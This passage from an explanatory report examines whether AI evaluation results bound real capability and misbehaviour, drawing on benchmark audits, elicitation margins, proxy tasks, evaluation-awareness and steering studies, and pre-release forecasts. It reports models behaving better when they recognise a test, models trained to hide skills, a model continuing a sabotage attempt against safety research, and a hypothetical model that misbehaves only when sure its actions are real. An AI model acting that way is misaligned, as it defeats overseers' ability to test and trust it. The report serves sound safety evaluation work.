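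OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one required a function with a particular name, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

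These percentages apply only to problems chosen because a model often failed them, and flawed tests cause failures. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may include more. Such flaws lower scores, so on their own they would leave a score valid as a lower bound.

The same audit found *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen test problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of these, it correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description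 did not mention. Contamination raises scores, but the audit does not show by how much.

Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems (80%), including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. It has then passed 369 of the 418 sound ones (88%). If it passed 35 or more of those 369 only because it remembered the solution, its success rate on sound problems without remembered solutions is below 80%. The reported score is then not a lower bound on that rate, even though the flawed tests made the model fail 51 problems.

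OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of all tasks), and human engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). Some of the flaws raise scores because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this was the engineers' most common complaint, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

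The best pass rate on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is 587 passes, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 passes were on tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests can account for at most 69 of these. The other 36 or more came from tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. A model can pass such a task by guessing what the tests require or by having seen the answer. OpenAI found contamination here too, though it was rarer and less severe than in SWE-bench Verified.

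### Would anyone use the code?

Most programmers want a change that the people in charge of a project will accept, not just one that passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' decisions for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and asked them to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of its 500 problems, without telling them who had written each one. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject nearly all the patches that failed the tests, so it had them review only 31 of those.

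The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These differences imply an average pass rate of about 58%, and average acceptance rates of about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

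METR's margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches. The 95% interval for that figure is about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap appeared in all three projects. The evidence that the gap was growing was weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but this result depended on which models METR included.

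So a pass rate of 58% was not a lower bound on the share of patches that maintainers would accept. But the acceptance rate may understate the models' usefulness, because they had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults.

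METR also checked how often tests reject valid patches, the error that OpenAI found so often. It found this in only one of the 27 problems (3.7%) for which maintainers reviewed failing patches. This conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it may seem, because a bad patch can deserve to fail even when the problem's test is flawed, and because OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems where models failed most. With only 27 problems, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

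### From test scores to help for a novice

Test results transfer less directly to real use when a person has to carry out the work. Models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised concern that they could help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 77 could use leading language models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three of these tasks.

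Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

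Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

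These novices did not benefit greatly from using models with high benchmark scores. The scores may still be valid lower bounds on how well the models answer questions that experts write. But to benefit, a novice must also ask the right question, notice wrong answers and have the manual skill to follow correct ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to do some of this, and 40% of the novices with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

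The trial also doesn't give an upper bound on the danger. It used models from mid-2025, and its participants had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better interfaces and specialised tools.

### Adding a margin

To get the upper bound that a release decision needs, a developer can add a margin m to the measured score s:

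C ≤ s + m

This holds exactly when m is at least the elicitation gap, C − s. Evaluators can't measure the new model's gap without knowing C, so they estimate it on earlier models by comparing an ordinary test with a much more thorough one. The margin is valid if the thorough test found everything the earlier model could do and the new model's gap is no larger. The first condition is hard to meet because a better method may always exist. The thorough test also gives only a lower bound on the earlier model's capability, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap, while a margin requires an upper bound.

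McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how much six models gained from larger budgets of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, with the variation they report.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
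| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

A margin from one benchmark clearly does not carry over to another. Some of the small gains may also be due more to the test than to the models. The budget for SWE-bench Pro less than doubled, and a larger budget helps little when the tests require something the instructions never mention.

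Variation in the gain matters as much as the average. Suppose a developer considers a mathematics score of 60% dangerous, and a new model scores 45%. Adding the average gain of 11.7 points gives 56.7%, below the limit, but adding another 11 points for variation gives 67.7%, above it. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope of the score curve at that limit, in points per tenfold increase in token budget. If the slope is 4 points, an attacker with a hundred times the budget would gain another 8 points, provided the trend continues and the attacker's tools are no better than the evaluators'.

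Evidence also suggests that the gap changes between model generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what models can do as the models advance. A margin that was large enough for Claude Opus 4 may therefore be too small for Claude Opus 4.6.

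Better tools can matter far more than a larger budget. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With new agent software, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Adding a margin of 12 points to the first score would have left it more than 50 points below the single-attempt result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar finding by METR that, on certain tasks, elicitation made much more difference than the model version.

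Prompts and tools may also miss skills that further training would reveal. *The Elicitation Game* reports experiments on models that researchers had trained to hide a skill. Careful prompting recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but on coding tasks only fine-tuning (further training on examples) recovered it from the models that hid it best. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have found almost no gap on the coding task and based the margin on that result. Because these models were trained to hide the skill, the results do not show how common such large hidden gaps are in ordinary models.

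For misuse, the margin only has to cover methods that attackers could use. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers because they can use and fine-tune versions of the model without safety training, while the public gets monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but they think current evaluations are very likely to miss important threats. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned), attackers gain the same access as evaluators. Attackers can also keep improving their tools after the evaluation ends, so the margin has to cover future methods for as long as the model is in use.

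Margins can also be expressed in training compute. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. If a developer tests its models after each fourfold increase in training compute, a model just short of the next test could have had four times as much compute as the last one tested. Better elicitation could multiply that by twenty, so the margin would have to cover a factor of 80. Barnett and Thiergart report that in 2024 the first version of Anthropic's safety framework and Google DeepMind's framework explicitly relied on a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability, and that OpenAI's relied on one implicitly.

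A margin also needs a clear threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing the evaluation, and testing both at that level and within a margin of it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, because its framework referred only to capabilities that could "threaten national security" or pose large-scale risks to public safety. No one can calculate whether a score plus a margin exceeds a threshold like that.

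### When the lower bound falls further behind

A constant margin is enough only if the tested lower bound stays a constant distance from the truth. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model when this happens. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If a system's true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

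F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of testing at level u. The more sensitive tests there are between x and y, the less likely it is that all of them miss.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the average gap between the true level and the estimate settles at 1/k. With k = 0.5, the estimate is 2 levels too low on average. But a margin of 2 levels would be too small more than a third of the time, and covering 95% of cases takes a margin of about 6 levels, more than half the scale.

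Now suppose the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because tests for severe dangers are harder to build. The average gap then grows from 1.9 levels when the system is at level 6 to 4.6 levels when it reaches 10. If the developer's danger threshold is level 5, the chance that no test has detected the crossing by level 10 rises from 8% to 41%. Testing four times as thoroughly below level 6 reduces that chance to 9%, but the average gap at level 10 is still 3.6 levels. If the threshold were level 8, the chance of missing the crossing would be 82% with either amount of testing below level 6, because tests at those levels can't detect a crossing at level 8.

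Bova and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the model, so the results show how a gap can grow but not how large it is for any real system. They also assume that a test never detects a capability the system lacks. Contaminated or lenient tests would break this assumption and could make the estimate too high.

### When failure on a proxy task is informative

Evaluators usually cannot test the dangerous task itself, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer task meant to stand in for it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that failure on the proxy supports a claim of safety only if success on the proxy is necessary for success on the dangerous task, so that a system that cannot do the proxy cannot do the dangerous task either. It is not enough for the proxy to be easier, or for good systems to tend to do well on both.

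For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can move through a company's network without being noticed, on the assumption that any serious attack requires this. If the model could instead persuade an employee to send it the files, it could fail the test and still carry out the attack. Let p be the chance that the model manages the proxy step in a real attempt, and a the chance that it succeeds by a route that avoids the step. Every successful attack either includes the step or avoids it, so

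chance of a successful attack ≤ p + a

If p is 2% and a is zero, the chance of success is at most 2%. If a is 10%, the limit is 12%, and testing the proxy more thoroughly would not reveal this, because such tests measure only p. These limits are per attempt, so an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Also, p has to be the model's success rate under the attacker's methods, so the margin for elicitation is still necessary. A model may also perform differently if it recognises the test. If the proxy's tests reject correct solutions, as many in the SWE-bench audits did, a failure is no evidence that the model cannot do the step. This flaw would be harmless for a lower bound on capability, but here it makes a dangerous model look safe.

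People can also make up for what a model lacks. A model that fails at one step of a laboratory procedure could still help a team if other software or an experienced colleague can handle that step. A proxy that tests only the model therefore supports a claim about only the model, unless nobody in the threat model could do the failed step without the model.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators who understand the possible routes to misuse as well as an attacker would could sometimes justify a proxy for misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify one for a system that acts on its own, because it might use routes that no human would think of. Predicting what future models will do also requires that the warning-sign capability be a prerequisite for the dangerous one and appear early enough for a test to catch it. If one improvement in training produces both at once, one model could pass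 every proxy test and the next could have the dangerous capability.

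## Which way does a model's recognition of a test push its results?

Evaluators who measure how often a model misbehaves usually assume that it behaves better when it recognises a test. The measured rate would then be a lower bound on the rate in deployment.

To see what this requires, suppose that recognition is all that differs between the two settings. Let a_test and a_dep be the shares of runs in which the model takes itself to be under test, and let v_aware and v_unaware be its violation rates with and without that recognition. Subtracting the deployment rate D from the measured rate M gives

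M − D = (a_test − a_dep) × (v_aware − v_unaware)

Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test. If it breaks a rule in 1% of runs where it thinks it is being tested and 3% of other runs, its violation rate is 2.2% in testing (M) and 2.9% in deployment (D), so the test understates the problem. If the 1% and 3% were swapped, M would be 1.8% and D would be 1.1%, so the test would overstate it. For most tests, a model probably recognises the test more often than it mistakes real use for one, so the sign of the error depends on whether the model breaks the rule more or less often when it thinks it is being tested.

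### Evidence for better behaviour under test

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the second factor by editing models' written reasoning and counting covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert actions became more common when the team removed passages that mentioned a test. They became less common when the team inserted such passages, taken from other transcripts, into reasoning that had none.

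Both effects were statistically clear, but neither edit changed the behaviour in every case. Hobbhahn suggests that several factors may have influenced the models at once, or that some recognition of the test may have remained after the visible text was deleted. He also cites an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, some of which represented fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

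Recognition can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. Hobbhahn reports that mentions of testing rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model, and that some alignment training at least doubled them. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test and does so 5% of the time otherwise. If training raises recognition from 10% to 20% of test runs and changes nothing else, the measured violation rate falls from 4.5% to 4%, even though the model behaves no better with users.

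### The effect varies by model and task

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that recognizing a test does not always push a model's results in the same direction. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the internal activity behind reasoning about tests from the activity behind ordinary reasoning, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the classifier found. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, these edits lowered QwQ-32B's rate of mentioning a test from 22.9% to zero or raised it to 54.7%.

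The behavioural test used about 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. One version of each task named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one. The table shows how often each model carried out the task.

| Model and target | Recognition suppressed | Unmodified | Recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B, invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
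| Qwen3-32B, real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

For Qwen3, suppressing recognition roughly doubled harmful compliance, which fits the usual assumption. For QwQ and Distill-Qwen, strengthening recognition increased compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model that recognizes a test may try to please the examiner, or may ignore the consequences because it treats them as unreal. With so few tasks, the changes of only a few points could be due to chance. The same edits made no significant difference on HarmBench and another set of requests, where a language model judged compliance.

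Results conflict even for a single model. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also suppressed recognition in QwQ-32B, by fixing the activity of neurons associated with mentioning a test. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, whereas in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment it carried out fewer harmful tasks. The two studies used different tasks and different edits, and either difference could explain the conflict. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite another study by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on several open models' answers.

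### Which test does the model think it is taking?

Part of the variation may come from what a model thinks the test measures. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they prompted the most talk of testing. A language model sorted the reasoning by whether it described a test of capabilities ("can I follow these instructions?") or of safety limits ("will I refuse?"). Qwen3-32B complied in 57.3% of runs where it described a capability test and 25.2% where it described a safety test, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap was 46 points when they steered the model towards recognising a test and 24 when they steered it away.

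This is probably because a model passes a test of instruction-following by writing what the user asked for, but passes a test of its limits by refusing. Recognizing a test would then push the same model to either comply with or refuse the same prompt, depending on which kind of test it thinks it is taking.

But the gap compares two kinds of recognition, and the sign of M − D depends on how runs with recognition compare with runs without it. The model refused in 34.7% of runs where it did not mention a test, 42.6% where it mentioned only a capabilities test, and 79.8% where it mentioned only a safety test. Refusal was more common with both kinds of recognition, but a suspicious-looking request could cause the model both to mention a test and to refuse.

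To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that did not mention a test and replaced one sentence with a statement about the user's purpose. Compared with the neutral "The user is testing me", all six statements about safety made refusal more common, and four of the five about capabilities made it less common. (One passage of the paper appears to swap the labels for refusal and compliance, but the paper's discussion supports the directions given here.) In the headline comparison, refusal rates differed by 21.9 points between testing the "ability to refuse" and testing whether the model can follow complex instructions. "Ability to refuse" is an obvious hint to refuse, so spontaneous reasoning may have a weaker effect.

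They also tried the reverse, cutting off the model's reasoning just before it mentioned a test. In 66% of the continuations, the model made the same kind of statement again. Deleting a remark about testing therefore does not necessarily remove the recognition behind it, which supports one of Hobbhahn's explanations for why his team's edits had only a partial effect.

### Recognition that a model never states

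Evaluators usually measure recognition by having a language model search transcripts for remarks about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound. They cite UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The model may have recognised the test only when asked, so neither figure measures a_test directly.

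The estimated deployment rate can depend heavily on which figure is used for a_test, the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose a model commits violations in 1% of test runs, never in a run it recognises as a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If, without recognition, it would have misbehaved as often in the recognised runs as in the others, the deployment rate is 1% / (1 − a_test). That is 1.02% if a_test is 2.3%, and 1.83% if it is 45.5%. But the most tempting scenarios may also look the most contrived, so the model may recognise the test more often in runs where it would have misbehaved. If it would have misbehaved in every recognised run, the deployment rate is 1% + a_test, which is 3.3% or 46.5%.

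Researchers have tried to detect unstated recognition from a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in the internal activity of each of six models that separated benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance. But a prompt's score along this direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was weaker than for a random direction. The direction may reflect unstated recognition, or only that benchmark questions look different from users' messages.

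To settle such questions, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%. On one set of agent tasks, the rate stayed below 1% even when the model was told, so the sign's absence there doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the test.

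They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity before it appeared, but none of the three families of methods they used did so reliably, even though the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. An evaluator who finds no internal trace of recognition therefore has little reason to conclude that the model did not recognize the test.

### Suppressing recognition and measuring again

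If recognition biases a score, evaluators can try to correct it by *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They find a direction for recognition by giving the model pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaging the differences in internal activity within the pairs. They then push the model's activity towards the real-user side, repeat the test and record the steered violation rate.

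*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested this on a model whose behaviour in both settings was known. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a function accepts) during evaluation but not in deployment, and describing a cue that always means a test. Further training reinforced the habit in evaluation settings. They took the steering direction from the original model, before any of this training. With steering, the trained model behaved as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present.

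This shows that a direction found in advance can suppress a response that develops later. However, the behaviour was a harmless coding habit with no obvious connection to refusal. In a safety test, the steered rate estimates the deployment rate well only if steering reduces recognition to its level in deployment, including recognition the model never states, and has no other effect on violations. The test inputs must also represent deployment, because steering cannot add situations that the evaluation does not cover.

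Feng and colleagues found that steering can easily have other effects. Suppressing 5,000 neurons cut mentions of testing from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% down to at most 1.4%. But in QwQ-32B, refusals also fell in runs that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of these mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the overall drop in refusals. Some of the neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of testing stayed rare. Attributing the whole drop to recognition would therefore overstate its effect.

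The effect of steering also depends on the direction used. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* compared nine steering strategies on Kimi K2.5. One, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, changed recognition and harmfulness together. Another reduced harm at every strength, whether recognition rose or fell. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite work in which unrelated control directions suppressed mentions of testing as effectively as purpose-built ones.

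Two steering directions can also remove the same amount of recognition but affect refusal differently. About 10.4% of Zhuang and Aranguri's unsteered runs mentioned only capabilities, and 10.9% mentioned only safety. If the differences in refusal were causal, removing all the capabilities-only recognition would lower the overall refusal rate by about 0.8 percentage points, while removing all the safety-only recognition would lower it by 4.9. Knowing only that steering had cut recognition by a third would not be enough to tell which kind it had removed.

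A steered rate can be higher or lower than the rate a model would show if it never recognised a test. It is sometimes treated as an upper bound because steering is supposed to remove the model's reason to behave well. Suppose a model violates a rule in 10% of test runs, and the rate would be 20% if it never recognised a test. Steering that removes half of this effect gives 15%. If the same steering also weakens refusal and adds 8 points, the result is 23%, which overshoots the true 20%. If it instead garbles some answers and removes 4 points, the result is 11%. Heidari and colleagues saw Qwen3-32B return empty replies at some steering strengths, and a grader would probably count those as harmless. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, suppressing recognition lowered QwQ's harmful compliance, so the steered rate was below even the unsteered test result.

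The steered rate is not a lower bound either, because steering can cause violations that the model would never commit in use. Evaluators can check for such side effects by repeating the test with random steering directions of equal strength. They can also steer the model in ordinary conversations where it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If refusals change there too, the steering is affecting more than the model's recognition of tests.

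### Separating the task from its surroundings

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured whether models recognised the test as well as how they behaved, but did not try to correct for that recognition. They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants inside an AI company. In some scenarios, a model had to help reduce another model's tendency to preserve itself. A separate language model played the user and wrote the tools' outputs.

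One measure counted how often models mentioned a test unprompted. A language model searched the transcripts for these mentions, and people reviewed what it flagged. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These rates include passing remarks, after which models often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5's rate was zero, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning.

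The simulator could also rewind a conversation and try another approach, and it often did so after the tested model voiced suspicion. The final branch therefore tends to contain less suspicion than earlier ones. Souly and colleagues recorded results for the final branch, for any branch and as an average over all branches. They note that rewinding might select branches where suspicion is merely harder to see, though they expect this effect to be minor for current models.

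The other measure was to ask the models directly, either by showing them two transcripts and asking which was more likely to be an evaluation, or by asking about a single transcript after it ended. Souly and colleagues used three sets of transcripts to find out what revealed a test: their colleagues' real work with the coding agent Claude Code, the same tasks summarised and run in the simulator, and the sabotage scenarios. If models can tell the first two sets apart, the simulated surroundings are revealing the test. If they recognise only the sabotage scenarios, the task is responsible.

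In the paired comparisons, most models did worse than chance at telling real work from its simulated version, and the best was right 62% of the time. All of them still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of recognition is less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in deployment, because the model would be just as likely to classify them as tests there. In the formula, a_test and a_dep would then be equal and the error would disappear. But they believe models are probably not yet used for tasks with such high stakes.

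Souly and colleagues reported no sabotage by any of the four models after people reviewed a sample of the transcripts that an automated grader had flagged. If recognizing a test suppresses sabotage, this result is a lower bound of zero, which is consistent with any true rate of sabotage. In later tests, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage, but when it tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

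### Can a safe test look like a dangerous deployment?

Better simulators may never entirely remove the difference between tests and deployment, because a test of dangerous behaviour has to be safe. Evaluators cannot let an untrusted model control a real power grid to see whether it would cause a blackout. But to be useful in deployment, a model needs some power to affect the world, and therefore some power to do harm. A sufficiently capable model might detect whether its actions have real effects, for example by checking whether a payment went through.

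Such a model would not need to be good at spotting tests in general. Like the unsafe twin in Liu's argument, it could misbehave only in situations that no safe test can cover. Suppose it can recognize 1 in 1,000 deployment situations as certainly real and can only guess about the rest. Asked to classify an equal mix of tests and real cases, it would be right 50.05% of the time at best, which no practical experiment could distinguish from chance. It could still misbehave in 0.1% of deployment situations after showing no misbehavior in testing.

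One reply is that current models have limited abilities, so evaluators may be able to bound what a model can detect. If skilled people search a test for anything that gives it away and find nothing, a model of similar ability might also fail to recognize it. But a model may notice patterns that people overlook, and training could give it simple habits that work as well as careful investigation.

Evaluators could also build a mock test and a mock deployment, both safe, and check whether the model can tell them apart. But both are tests, and a model that recognised this could behave well in both. The real difference may also be easier to detect than the mock one. For example, if every test is set in the present, a model could recognise deployment from a date one year later. Methods for detecting recognition have a similar problem, because checking them properly requires deployment data, which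 do not exist before release.

Replaying real users' conversations removes many of the visible cues, but a model asked to send an email during a replay still cannot send one. The argument is also weaker where deployment itself is restricted. If a person must approve every change that a coding assistant proposes, the proposals have no immediate effect in testing or in real use, so a test can match real use closely. Tests differ most from real use for systems that act for long periods without approval.

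A model that recognises every test may not act on that recognition, so the argument removes a guarantee without showing that the model is dangerous. It supports treating measured misbehaviour as a lower bound only for a model that hides bad behaviour from evaluators. Tests would overstate the misbehaviour of a model that treats a simulation as permission. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, the unmodified QwQ carried out harmful tasks almost twice as often when the target was invented as when it was real. An obviously artificial test would therefore overstate the harm that model does to real targets.

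## How well have forecasts made before release matched behaviour after it?

Developers can check a bound or a correction by writing down a forecast before release and counting what happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, and worked out retrospectively what their method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Their published rates can also be used to check whether the error at one release can correct the forecast for the next, which they did not test.

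### How the replay works

The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated tool searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not tracked before, and a grader counts the known kinds. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader counts violations in real conversations with the new model.

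The new model generates only one reply per conversation, so the forecast leaves out how users react to it over several turns. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were ways of misleading users, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for the other nine categories it also read the private reasoning behind the reply.

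### An amended forecast

Williams and colleagues publicly filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and their statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates.

They predicted that the simulation would beat two simpler methods. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other derives its forecast from the new model's failure rate on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user requests selected because earlier models had answered them badly.

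The conversion of the Challenging Prompts contained a programming error, and GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better. Correcting them raised the p-value for the comparison with the previous model's rates from 0.20 to 0.66, and for the comparison with Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not count the second result as confirmation, even though it is below 0.05, because the mistakes were found and corrected after they had seen the outcomes.

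### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

The simulation and the Challenging Prompts each gave 27 predictions of whether a behaviour would become more or less common, covering nine categories of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times. Overall, the simulation was right in 20 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16, and the simulation's whole advantage came from the large changes. Small changes are harder to predict, and a wrong prediction about them usually matters less.

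The team predicted the direction of change by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, which removes any error that affects both simulations equally. For harassment, the simulated rate fell from 34.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 to 29.2 for GPT-5.2, a factor of 1.17. The real rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0, a factor of 1.26. Comparing the forecast of 29.2 with GPT-5.1's real rate of 70.4 would have suggested a fall of more than half.

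A forecast could predict the right direction of change and still fail as a bound on the later rate. Eight of the 13 large changes were increases, and in all eight the forecast was below the rate that followed. Forecasts were also too low for the four other behaviours that became about 1.5 times as common or more with GPT-5.4. Selection explains part of this, because choosing cases where the real rate rose a lot favours cases where the forecast was too low. Still, a developer who had treated these forecasts as upper limits would have been wrong every time a behaviour became much more common.

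### No overall gain over last release's rates

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the categories differ so much in how common they are that any method that ranks them correctly will produce a high correlation. A better test is whether the simulation predicts rates better than assuming no change.

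For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not a better forecast overall than the previous model's rate. It was closer to the rate after release in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 replies.

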